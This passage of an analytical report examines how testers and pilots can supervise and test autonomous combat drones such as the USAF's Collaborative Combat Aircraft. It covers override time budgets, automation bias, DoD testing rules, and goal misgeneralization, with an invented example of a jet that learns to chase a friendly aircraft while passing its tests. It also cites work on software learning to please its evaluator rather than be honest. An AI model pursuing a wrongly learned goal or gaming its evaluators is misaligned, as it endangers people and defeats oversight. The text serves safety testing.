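| 5 | 16 s | 40 s | 9.6 km |
| 8 | 30.6 s | 70 s | 18.4 km |

The pilot still has to decide and send the order, and in a single-seat fighter also has to fly and survive. An alarm could greatly shorten the wait if it detects the fault. Without an alarm, one pilot could plausibly control eight jets only if they need almost no live supervision in a close fight.

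Experiments with several drones can also show whether pilots distrust only the faulty one. The study described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* put 13 experienced fighter pilots through six cockpit-simulator scenarios, four of which included an unreliable drone. Pilots will override sound behaviour if one faulty drone makes them distrust all the others, and will miss the fault if they trust every drone equally.

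### The Patriot shootdowns

Human supervision of the Patriot air defence system has failed in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen in total. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents in *Patriot System Performance* (2005).

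The board found that Patriot had done well against its intended targets, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

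At that ratio, even an accurate system raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it identified all nine missiles and mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only 1 sortie in 1,000 (an invented figure). It would mistake 41 friendly aircraft for missiles, so 82% of its alarms would be false. An operator who had learned to trust the system because it was right 99.9% of the time would trust its alarms too much.

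A crew can have time to step in but too little information to know that it should. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, ten times the 6 seconds in the basic time budget. But the system had classified the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery's radar, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic identification signal. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery and lacked a full picture of the aircraft in the area.

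The Defense Science Board also criticised the identification equipment, whose weaknesses had already appeared in exercises, and the poor sharing of information between units. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. Requiring the crew's approval to fire would not have saved the Tornado if they had given it on the same evidence. Testers of combat aircraft should therefore include cases in which the display is wrong, and check whether the supervisor has another source to compare it with.

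### Over-reliance, and what reduces it

People monitor automation less well when it seldom fails. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. More reliable mission software could therefore make its supervisors worse at catching its failures, and a detection rate measured on an early, unreliable version may not hold for a later one.

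For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not fighter pilots, but the result is a reason to be wary of short training courses, which could leave pilots with just enough knowledge to be overconfident.

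Defenders of human supervision reply that designers can do a good deal about this. In the complacency experiment, volunteers who had only the engines to monitor caught most of the failures, so giving a supervisor fewer tasks, or only one kind of decision, should help. The findings on experience suggest that thorough training can help too, and Smith and Schnell's attention system improved performance in real flight. Cropsey wants controls as intuitive as a phone's, and wants the Air Force to make its mistakes with them in simulation first.

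Pilots will get more practice with real drones in December 2026, when CCAs join Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. An Air Force officer preparing the drones for service expects such exercises to build "trust in the CCA", according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). If the drones work well throughout, the pilots will also learn not to watch them closely. The exercise would therefore test supervision better if the organizers deliberately made some drones misbehave, within safe limits.

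Better design can shorten some steps more than others. If an alert cuts the time to notice from 3 seconds to 1, the basic case uses 2.4 km instead of 3.6 km. Training might take another second off the decision and cut this to 1.8 km. The link delay and the jet's own response time would remain, and in a fight at closer range the jet would still have to follow limits that someone set before take-off.

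## Operational testing and the decision to field: the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing, the stage at which military users try out an aircraft in realistic conditions. The test aircraft must be representative of those that will enter service, the operators must be trained, and the tests must include the full range of threats expected during the aircraft's life. A squadron that has just received the aircraft is a better test of whether ordinary users can predict and overrule it than test pilots and engineers who have spent months with it and know how it tends to fly.

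On the same day in December 2024, the Pentagon issued a companion document, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, for systems that use AI or act autonomously. It requires operational testers to measure several parts of controllability.

### Tests the developers have not seen

The manual divides an AI model's data into four sets. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to tune it. Developers and testers share a test set for measuring how well the finished model works. Only the testers have the independent test set, which must not share any items with the other three and must include examples unlike the training data.

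For example, developers might train software to recognise aircraft in infrared images using pictures taken over desert. Testers might then withhold some desert pictures, some taken over snow and some from a faulty camera. If the software identifies 98% of the aircraft in the shared test set but only 80% in the withheld one, the testers can check its score on the withheld desert pictures alone. A low score would mean that the software performs poorly on any new picture, while a high score would point to the snow or the camera as the cause.

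A withheld set of test scenarios loses some of its value each time developers learn their score. Suppose 20 versions of the software each have a true success rate of 90%, and testers score each version on 100 scenarios. If the versions' failures are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 95%, and anyone who chooses it will wrongly think it is better than the others. The Department of Defense wants this independent set to grow over time, which helps as long as testers also retire scenarios that the developers have worked out.

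The manual also requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. It doesn't prescribe a method, but testers could pause a simulation and ask pilots which of four things the jet will do next. Suppose the pilots are right in 45 of 50 ordinary situations and 12 of 30 unfamiliar ones. Testers who looked only at the overall score of 71% would miss that the pilots scored 40% in the unfamiliar situations, not far above the 25% they would get by guessing.

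Testers must also evaluate human override by finding out whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react before it does harm. They must document surprises, even harmless ones. If most occur when two jets chase the same target, for example, the next test can concentrate on that situation.

After the aircraft enters service, operational testers still have to support monitoring, which can include automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a way to return to an earlier version of the software or a safer mode. They must also make it possible to detect data drift, a change in the inputs a system receives, such as signals from a new enemy radar. An earlier version is a useful fallback only if it still suits the aircraft and the enemy. For example, if the latest update dealt with a new kind of jamming, the previous version may be more dangerous than the current one.

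### The exclusion for reinforcement learning

As issued in December 2024, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI" (paragraph 1.1.b). The Department of Defense promised to update the manual when procedures for testing such software mature, but set no date. For now the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from examples with known answers, such as pictures labelled with the type of aircraft.

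Starting there is practical because a labelled picture has a right answer, and the software's answer does not affect the next picture. In a dogfight, several moves may be good and each one changes what follows, so testers cannot collect all the situations in advance. They would instead have to withhold opponents, starting positions and mission rules, and let each fight run.

The paragraph does not make clear whether having one component trained by reinforcement learning excludes the whole aircraft from the manual or only that component. The second reading makes more sense, because otherwise a programme could avoid the manual by adding a small learned part. On that reading, the manual would cover the software that recognises enemy aircraft but not the learned tactics for fighting them.

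Directive 3000.09 and the general instruction on operational testing still apply to the tactics. The directive includes rules on realistic tests, emergent behaviour and retesting. The Pentagon's guidebooks on developmental testing offer methods but are not binding.

The tactics would not be subject to the AI-specific requirements for withheld tests, testers' access to training data and trained models, and measurement of what users can predict. A programme can adopt all of these voluntarily, and a careful one would. But under the manual, a jet with learned tactics could complete its operational test without anyone asking the pilots what it would do next.

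### The test record so far

The Air Force ordered the CCA into production while it was still in developmental testing. The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, less than two years after the programme began, according to an Air Force release published by ASDNews as *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes to Air for Flight Testing* (2025). The YFQ-44A followed in October (Trevithick, *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, 2026). The table lists the main public events since then.

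| Date | Event | Evidence about performance | Evidence about controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and October 2025 | First flights | Both designs can fly | Very little |
| Early 2026 | Flights with separate vendors' mission software | One vendor's software controlled a jet for over four hours | The jet carried out commands from the ground, according to its manufacturer |
| From February 2026 | Flights with inert missiles | How the jets handle with a missile aboard | In simulated launches, the jet followed its operator's commands |
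| Early April 2026 | Air Force operators fly the YFQ-44A | Several sorties, including weapons loading | People other than test pilots and engineers could give the jet tasks in flight |
| 6 April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes after take-off | A fault in the new autopilot | None about the mission software |
| July 2026 | The YFQ-44A fires a missile | The launch worked | The jet fired when ordered to |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | The jet carried out simulated combat tasks | It followed high-level orders from another cockpit |
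| November 2026 | The YFQ-42A fires a missile | The launch from an internal bay worked | Earlier flights had checked that it followed commands precisely |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from announcements by the Air Force or the manufacturers, which seldom give the number of attempts or failures. The announcements show jets doing what an operator ordered, which is necessary for control, but they do not describe an operator noticing bad tactics and correcting them.

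The April exercise came closest to operational testing. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* describes it as the first time Air Force operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, took independent control of a CCA. Airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit did the flight checks, loaded and unloaded weapons, started the automatic taxi and take-off, and assigned the jet tasks in flight. The flights were meant to refine the procedures for deploying and supporting the aircraft, so they tested the ground routine at least as much as the tactics.

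*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that by late November the General Atomics jet was also flying with crewed fighters. Such flights could be good evidence that the drone is predictable if testers wrote down where it should be at each moment and measured how far it strayed. A photograph of a neat formation shows only that the drone was in the right place at one moment.

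Both designs are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. The Air Force will not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and has promised only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Operational testers may use data from such exercises, but the Department of Defense instruction still requires dedicated tests for whatever an exercise leaves out.

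### The crash and the production order

A safety review traced the YFQ-42A crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The crash destroyed the jet but hurt nobody, and flights resumed in May with corrected software. The accident shows that a supervisor who can overrule the aircraft's tactics may still lose it to a fault in the flight autonomy software. The autopilot is part of that software, so the accident is not evidence against any vendor's tactics.

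General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week that the company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The new autopilot, designed for sharp turns at high g, had flown only about 43 times. Even if none of those flights had ended in a crash, they would have ruled out only loss rates above about 7% per flight, and the older autopilot's hours could do little to lower that figure.

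Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the programme was set up to learn, even by "failing forward". The Air Force argues that it is better to take risks in testing than in operations, and this crash is a fair example. The Air Force lost one drone in the California desert, whereas the same fault in service could have destroyed several or killed a pilot flying nearby. The argument holds only if testing finds the serious faults before the aircraft enters service, which depends on how much testing is done first.

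On 17 June, four weeks after the flights resumed, the Air Force ordered both designs into production. The order came four months ahead of schedule. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, Helfrich told reporters that the crash was not a factor and that the Air Force had considered schedule, cost and performance. Trevithick described the programme at the time as "still deep in the developmental phase".

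Ordering production is a separate decision from fielding. Operational testers need aircraft like those that will enter service, and Anduril says its first production jets will support further testing. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft, so it can correct bad tactics after a jet has left the factory. Hardware is harder to change. If testing found that the jet's wing blocked its radio link in a hard turn, the Air Force would have to modify every aircraft it had already accepted.

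### Who decides to fire

In the July launch, Anduril's software received a target track, which is data on a target's position and movement. An operator then ordered the jet to engage, and it fired, as a company executive explained in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The missile was inert and the target existed only as data, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The YFQ-42A also fired at a digital target in November.

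The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the jet can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person approves the target and sets the limits, and the jet then manoeuvres and chooses when to launch.

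An operator's control over a shot depends heavily on how long the approval to fire lasts. If the jet must fire within two seconds, the situation will have changed little since the operator approved the shot. If it may fire at any time in the next five minutes, a friendly aircraft could cross the missile's path after the operator has turned to another task. The Air Force has not announced a limit on how long an approval can last.

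Testers can also check that the jet never fires without an order by giving it everything else it needs for a good shot. They could add orders that are incomplete, out of date or meant for another aircraft. Ruling out a rate of one unauthorised launch in 1,000 cases would again take 2,995 trials without one, most of which could be run in simulation with the real flight software. The operators gave the order in both live shots, so those shots don't show what the jet does without one.

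The Air Force's announcements of the production contracts and the July launch do not mention a senior review under Directive 3000.09. The CCA does not need a review if it is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode. If it has such a mode, the first review should have taken place before formal development, and so before the June contracts, which covered "engineering and manufacturing development" as well as production. The omission is consistent with an exemption, but officials may have held a review without announcing it.

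A software update that let the jet choose its own targets would make it an autonomous weapon, even with no change to the airframe. Someone outside the vendor should check whether each update does this, because a tester who looks only at whether the new version fights better could miss it.

There is also little public information on how the vendors made their software. The three products competing for the first aircraft are Shield AI's Hivemind, Collins's Sidekick and Anduril's Lattice, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Air Force Goes Split Buy*. Shield AI trained the software it flew on the X-62A, so some of its CCA tactics may well be learned too. Outsiders don't know the mix of written and trained tactics in each product, so they cannot tell how far Manual 5000.101 covers it.

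In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120 from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet meant for a similar role, and hit a real target, a jet-powered drone. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, also reports that a Turkish Kizilelma drone had fired at a physical target earlier that month. A real target reflects radar, and its actual position can differ from the position in the data, so the Australian shot tested more of the chain from sensor to missile than the American ones did. It is therefore better evidence of performance, though one hit in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. It adds little evidence about controllability, because hitting an intended target does not show whether anyone could have called off the attack.

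### Retesting after an update

The Air Force wants mission software that it can update easily and can order from any of six vendors over six years. Two types of jet and six vendors make 12 combinations of aircraft and software, before counting software versions. The shared software standard should make each combination work, but tactics tuned to one jet's speed and turning ability may not suit the other. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system, so software that did well on the FQ-44 would still need testing on the FQ-42.

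Thorough testing can take longer than the interval between software updates. The requirement in the earlier example needed 299 trials without a failure, or 75 flights at four trials each. At five flights a week, that takes 15 weeks. If the vendor released a new version every four weeks, three more would be out by the end of the test, and the result would apply to software nobody planned to use.

Stopping the updates would be a poor solution, because some correct dangerous faults and others respond to new enemy tactics. A jet with old, fully tested software may therefore be less safe and less effective against those tactics. But frequent updates also create more chances to introduce new faults. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and a quick set of tests catches 80% of such faults. The chance that at least one fault gets through is about 5% after 12 updates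 and 18% after 50.

The manual requires each programme manager to set criteria in advance for when a change after fielding will trigger new operational tests. It calls for as much test automation as possible, including regression tests, which repeat old tests to see whether an update has broken something that used to work. The general instruction also requires testers to check whether later changes have undermined data they had already accepted.

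Differential testing, another of the manual's methods, is a good way to decide how much testing to repeat. Testers feed the old and new versions the same inputs and look for differences. If the two versions choose the same action in all but 40 of 100,000 recorded situations, testers can examine those 40 and test the worrying ones in flight. They also need to let some simulated fights run to the end, because one slightly different decision can lead to a completely different fight, as Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team found when it changed processors.

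The comparison can help testers decide how much the old evidence is still worth. Suppose the old version passed 299 trials and the new one has passed 20. The Bayesian formula used earlier to combine simulations with flights can also combine two versions, with a weight $w$ for each old trial:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/(1+20+299w)}$$

| Weight of each old trial | Failure rate that testers can rule out, with 95% confidence |
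|---|---|
| 0 (the new version is a different program) | Above 13.3% |
| 0.1 | Above 5.7% |
| 0.5 | Above 1.7% |
| 1 (the versions behave identically) | Above 0.9% |

The weight is a judgment, and a vendor will usually want a higher one than a tester would. A high weight is especially hard to justify after retraining. The manual warns that training on the same inputs can produce a different model each time, so even a vendor that only repeated the training would have new software to test.

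A programme could let vendors update their software as often as they liked for test flights, and freeze one version for the operational squadrons about every six months. Every version would go through the automated tests, and the frozen ones would also get a longer operational test. Urgent fixes would need a shorter route to the squadrons, with tighter limits on use, such as no firing at close range until the longer test was complete. The drawback is that the squadrons' software could be out of date by up to six months plus the length of the test.

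### Fewer testers and a faster schedule

The operational test office has lost most of its civilian staff, leaving fewer people for independent testing of this kind. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut functions that the law did not require. The office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also removed 90 of the 173 programmes on its oversight list. If it added none, the load rose from about 1.6 programmes per civilian employee to about 2.8.

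These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some in areas they did not know well, and that this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. One of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare, which matters for uncrewed jets because operators may have to stop them while their communications are being jammed.

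Hegseth's reasons were that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, that the office slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Some removals from the list were sensible because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programmes. The office also stopped overseeing a large bunker-busting bomb after the Air Force dropped 14 in combat and they worked as intended, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. But for some programmes the office decided that oversight was no longer needed, and the public account does not explain each decision.

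The staff's warning is a forecast by people whose colleagues had lost their jobs. Checking it against a count of faulty weapons would take years, because the faults in question are the ones that testers missed. Still, one person checking nearly three programmes has less time to question a contractor's claims about any of them, and testing learned tactics takes more specialised knowledge than testing most weapons.

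DOT&E's latest yearly review, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), appeared in March. It covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, when the YFQ-42A had been flying for about a month and the YFQ-44A had not yet flown. The two jets' missile launches, the crash, and the flights under an F-22 pilot's direction all happened after that date, so the next report will be the first that could cover them.

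Speed and testing need not conflict as much as the dispute suggests. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated short cycles, and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that some programmes that entered a rapid purchasing route with immature technology still delivered late.

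The vendor that wins the CCA software competition must reach the standard for initial operating capability, the point at which a unit can first use the system, by summer 2027. To finish even the single 299-trial test by the end of June, at five flights a week, the Air Force would have to freeze the software by mid-March. Any failure that required a new version could restart the count.

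## Would these tests reveal a wrongly learned goal?

A jet could fly safely, obey every stop order and win its test fights while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. Researchers call one form of this fault goal misgeneralization. The software was trained with a correct reward and stays competent in a new situation, but it pursues the wrong goal. Nobody notices during training because the intended and learned goals lead to the same actions.

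### Telling it apart from other faults

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a wrongly learned goal by the software's behaviour. In the new situation, the software has the abilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. The software doesn't have to contain a representation of a goal, let alone a desire. If it lacks the abilities, it is incompetent, and the failure doesn't count as a wrongly learned goal.

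Software with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward its engineers used in training. A badly written reward, by contrast, gives high scores to behaviour nobody wanted, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

| Fault | How the jet flies in the new situation | Its score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written reward | Competently | High |
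| Incompetence | Badly | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently | Low |

The head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials scored well under the reward formula, so they were not an example of goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can write an imperfect reward and the system can then also generalize badly from it.

Langosco and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. They compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the software takes:

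$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum covers possible goals $R$, and the second covers "devices" $d$, which are policies that pursue no goal. In both sums, $\eta$ is the plausibility of each goal or device before anyone has seen the path. The software has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and the first sum is larger on average. On a small grid, this method gave a path to the goal's old location a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, and gave a path that got stuck a probability of about 7%.

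The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so it has little direct use for a jet. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low reward". An air force would have to define it, for example by counting any attack on an unassigned aircraft as a failure.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their software only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

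The researchers then tested whether the software had instead learned to head for the wall at the end or just to go right. They made the wall passable, and the character ran on through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "go right" much better.

A plain success rate can hide a wrongly learned goal, because a character that ignores the coin will often bump into it while moving through the level. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the software got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. Even that small difference may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

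Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in software that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert partner showed it the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the software kept following and was penalised repeatedly, even though it received its past rewards as an input. A jet that had trained only behind good flight leaders might likewise learn to follow the leader instead of carrying out the mission.

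In another of their examples, the software had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present. In games of 200 steps, it destroyed most of the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Software trained in games of 100 steps did not have this problem. Testers should therefore make some test fights as long as a real mission, because a fault may appear only after the point where the usual test ends.

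More training of the same kind may not correct a wrongly learned goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that software may learn the wrong goal (goal misgeneralization) when its training environment is consistent with more than one. It adds that software may learn to predict its evaluator's judgments instead of being honest, even if every judgment during training was correct.

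### A jet that chases the wrong aircraft

In an invented example, a vendor trains the software that chooses a jet's tactics in simulated fights with one enemy and two friendly aircraft. An operator assigns the enemy as the target, and the software receives a label identifying the assigned aircraft. The reward is sound because it gives a point for shooting down that aircraft and takes one away for attacking any other.

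In every training fight, however, the enemy turns at up to 7 g and the friendly aircraft never exceed 4 g, so the assigned aircraft always manoeuvres hardest. The software learns to chase the hardest-manoeuvring aircraft and ignores the label. It wins 95% of its fights, the same as if it had learned the right goal. On a mission, a friendly pilot turns at 8 g to dodge a missile while the assigned enemy flies a gentle curve, and the jet chases the friendly aircraft.

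| Layer of testing | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Miss it | "Attack only the assigned aircraft" is the right rule, but nothing runs at this stage |
| Simulation | Misses it, unless friendly aircraft turn harder than the target | Until then, both goals produce the same flying |
| Run-time limits | Limit the damage | A monitor can enforce a minimum distance and block some shots, but it does not change the goal |
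| Flight build-up | Misses it at first | The early fights include only one other aircraft |
| Abort | Limits the damage | A stop order works whichever aircraft the jet is chasing, so a successful test reveals nothing about the goal |
| Override | Limits the damage and may detect it | A supervisor may see the jet turn the wrong way, but perhaps too late |
| Operational test | Has the best chance of detecting it | Pilots on both sides fly as they choose and create combinations nobody planned |

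A programme is more likely to catch a wrongly learned goal if its requirements specify the conditions as well as the rule. For example, it could require the jet to attack only the assigned aircraft, "including when another aircraft manoeuvres harder". STPA, the hazard analysis done on paper, might lead a team to add those words, because analysts who list "the jet pursues an unassigned aircraft" as an unsafe command then have to ask how it could arise. They would learn that the fault is possible, but not whether this jet has it.

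Simulation results depend on how the friendly aircraft fly. If testers reuse the gentle manoeuvres from training, the autonomous jet could pass a million fights. Testing every pair of conditions may not help, because the list of conditions can include "friendly jet nearby" without specifying how hard that jet turns. If testers vary the manoeuvres at random and a friendly aircraft out-turns the target in 1 fight in 200, a set of 299 fights has a 78% chance of including at least one where this happens.

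Testers still have to look at the individual failures. With those odds, the jet's success rate would fall from 95% to about 94.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, they would need about 35,000 fights with this jet and another 35,000 with one that had the right goal. But a tester who replayed a single failed fight could see at once that the jet had left the enemy and turned towards a friend.

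Run-time limits might save the friendly pilot. A monitor could keep the two aircraft apart and block any shot at an aircraft other than the one the operator approved. The jet would still chase the friendly aircraft as closely as the monitor allowed, leaving the enemy free to attack. Repeated blocked shots at friendly aircraft in the monitor's log would be a strong clue to the fault.

One-on-one fights in the flight build-up cannot expose this fault because the only other aircraft is both the assigned target and the hardest-manoeuvring one, so a system with either goal could produce clean results. DARPA's September 2023 dogfights had this limitation because they set the X-62A against a single F-16.

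Comparing flights with predictions can also miss a wrongly learned goal. Suppose a jet has learned to chase any aircraft that turns hard, and testers predict its behaviour by running its own software in a simulator. The jet will chase a hard-turning friendly aircraft both in the simulator and in flight, so the flight will match the prediction even though the jet chased the wrong aircraft. Testers also need a prediction written from the mission orders alone, such as "the jet turns towards the assigned enemy".

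A supervisor might catch the mistake, but a jet chasing the wrong aircraft competently looks less faulty than one that wobbles or suddenly dives. It might be turning towards the friendly aircraft to set up a later attack on the enemy. If considering that possibility adds 5 seconds to the 3 seconds that the basic time budget allows for noticing a fault, the supervisor's order takes effect after 11 seconds. At a closing speed of 600 m/s, the aircraft would by then be 6.6 km closer. Tests of override should therefore include planted faults that make the jet fly smoothly towards the wrong aircraft.

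Operational testing has the best chance of revealing a wrongly learned goal because real pilots do not keep to the vendor's limits. If a friendly aircraft out-turns the target in 1 fight in 20, a test of 40 fights has an 87% chance of including at least one such fight. An opposing pilot who is free to experiment may also discover that the jet stops chasing anyone who flies gently. Testers could still blame a single wrong chase on a bad radar track, so they would need to replay it with correct data. The Pentagon's AI testing manual, which requires withheld tests, does not apply to reinforcement learning, so a programme might never stage such fights deliberately.

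### Separating the two cues

Testers can expose the fault directly with a small experiment in which they put two aircraft in front of the jet and separately vary which one is the assigned target and which one manoeuvres harder.

| What the software learned | Assigned aircraft manoeuvres harder | Other aircraft manoeuvres harder |
|---|---|---|
| Chase the assigned aircraft | Chases the assigned aircraft | Chases the assigned aircraft |
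| Chase the hardest-manoeuvring aircraft | Chases the assigned aircraft | Chases the other aircraft |

Only the fights in the right-hand column can show which of the two goals the jet learned. If the other aircraft manoeuvres harder in 29 fights and the jet chases the assigned one every time, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails to do so in fewer than 1 in 10 such fights. To claim fewer than 1 in 100, they need 299 such fights without a failure.

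It is hard to know which cues to separate, because testers cannot safely guess which one the software has picked up. The assigned aircraft might also have been the nearest in every training fight, or the fastest, or the first one the radar detected. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young also used mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

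Brown and Young's method suggests a broader test. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. They used some of the choices to score every object, and in about 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents had fairly consistent, measurable preferences even in situations their training had never covered.

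The same approach could work for a jet in simulation. With six features that can each be high or low, such as speed, distance and turning rate, there are 64 kinds of aircraft and 2,016 pairs. Testers would assign each aircraft in a pair in turn and run 100 fights per assignment, for a total of 403,200 fights. If each lasts three minutes and runs in real time, 1,000 computers would finish in about 20 hours. The feature that matters could still be one that nobody listed.

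Brown and Young also found that goals from a first stage of training could persist after a second stage with a different goal. So if a vendor finds that its network learned to chase the wrong thing and retrains the same network on better fights, some of the old preference may survive. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with good accuracy in these mazes. Nobody knows yet whether this would work for software as complicated as a jet's, but the maze result is a good reason for testers to ask vendors for the full training history.

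Vendors can also train on fights that separate the cues, to prevent the fault. In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the share needed varies. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents on three maze tasks and varied the proportion of levels in which the true and false goals led to different behaviour. With ordinary randomised training, the fault persisted in two tasks until the proportion reached about 10%, while about 1% was enough in the third.

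They also explain why rare examples have little effect. If only 1 training fight in 200 separates the cues, software with the wrong goal loses at most 0.5% of the available reward (when each fight is worth between 0 and 1). Training that stops slightly short of the best possible score can settle for that. To counter this, they used a second program that looks for levels where the agent has the most regret, a technical term for the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it gets:

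$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. In the jet example, a fight with a friendly aircraft that turns hard would have high regret, because a good policy would shoot down the enemy while this one chases the friendly aircraft. The second program would therefore make such fights more common in training.

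In the mazes this generally worked better than ordinary training. The best version worked at every proportion above zero that the researchers tried, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible score, which nobody has for a dogfight. A more practical version estimated that score from the agent's own past results, and it did worse than ordinary training in the hardest task. The method also needs a way to find or create the right situations. If the simulator cannot make friendly aircraft turn harder than 4 g, the second program will never find the relevant fights.

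### Looking inside the software

Testers might not have to stage every fight if they could see what the software relies on. The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems recommends cognitive instrumentation, meaning built-in tools that record sensor readings, the software's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that lead to a decision. Testers could use these records to work out whether bad behaviour came from a coding error, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook states that resources for this "are lacking" and refers readers to research on explainable AI. It also notes that instrumentation may not be enough to make some AI components understandable.

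One useful check needs only access to the network's inputs and outputs. Testers take recordings of earlier fights, move the "assigned" label from the enemy to a friendly aircraft, change nothing else, and see whether the jet's choice changes. They should do this offline. If the choice hardly ever changes, the software isn't using the label. If it does change, the label has some influence, though perhaps not enough to outweigh an 8 g turn.

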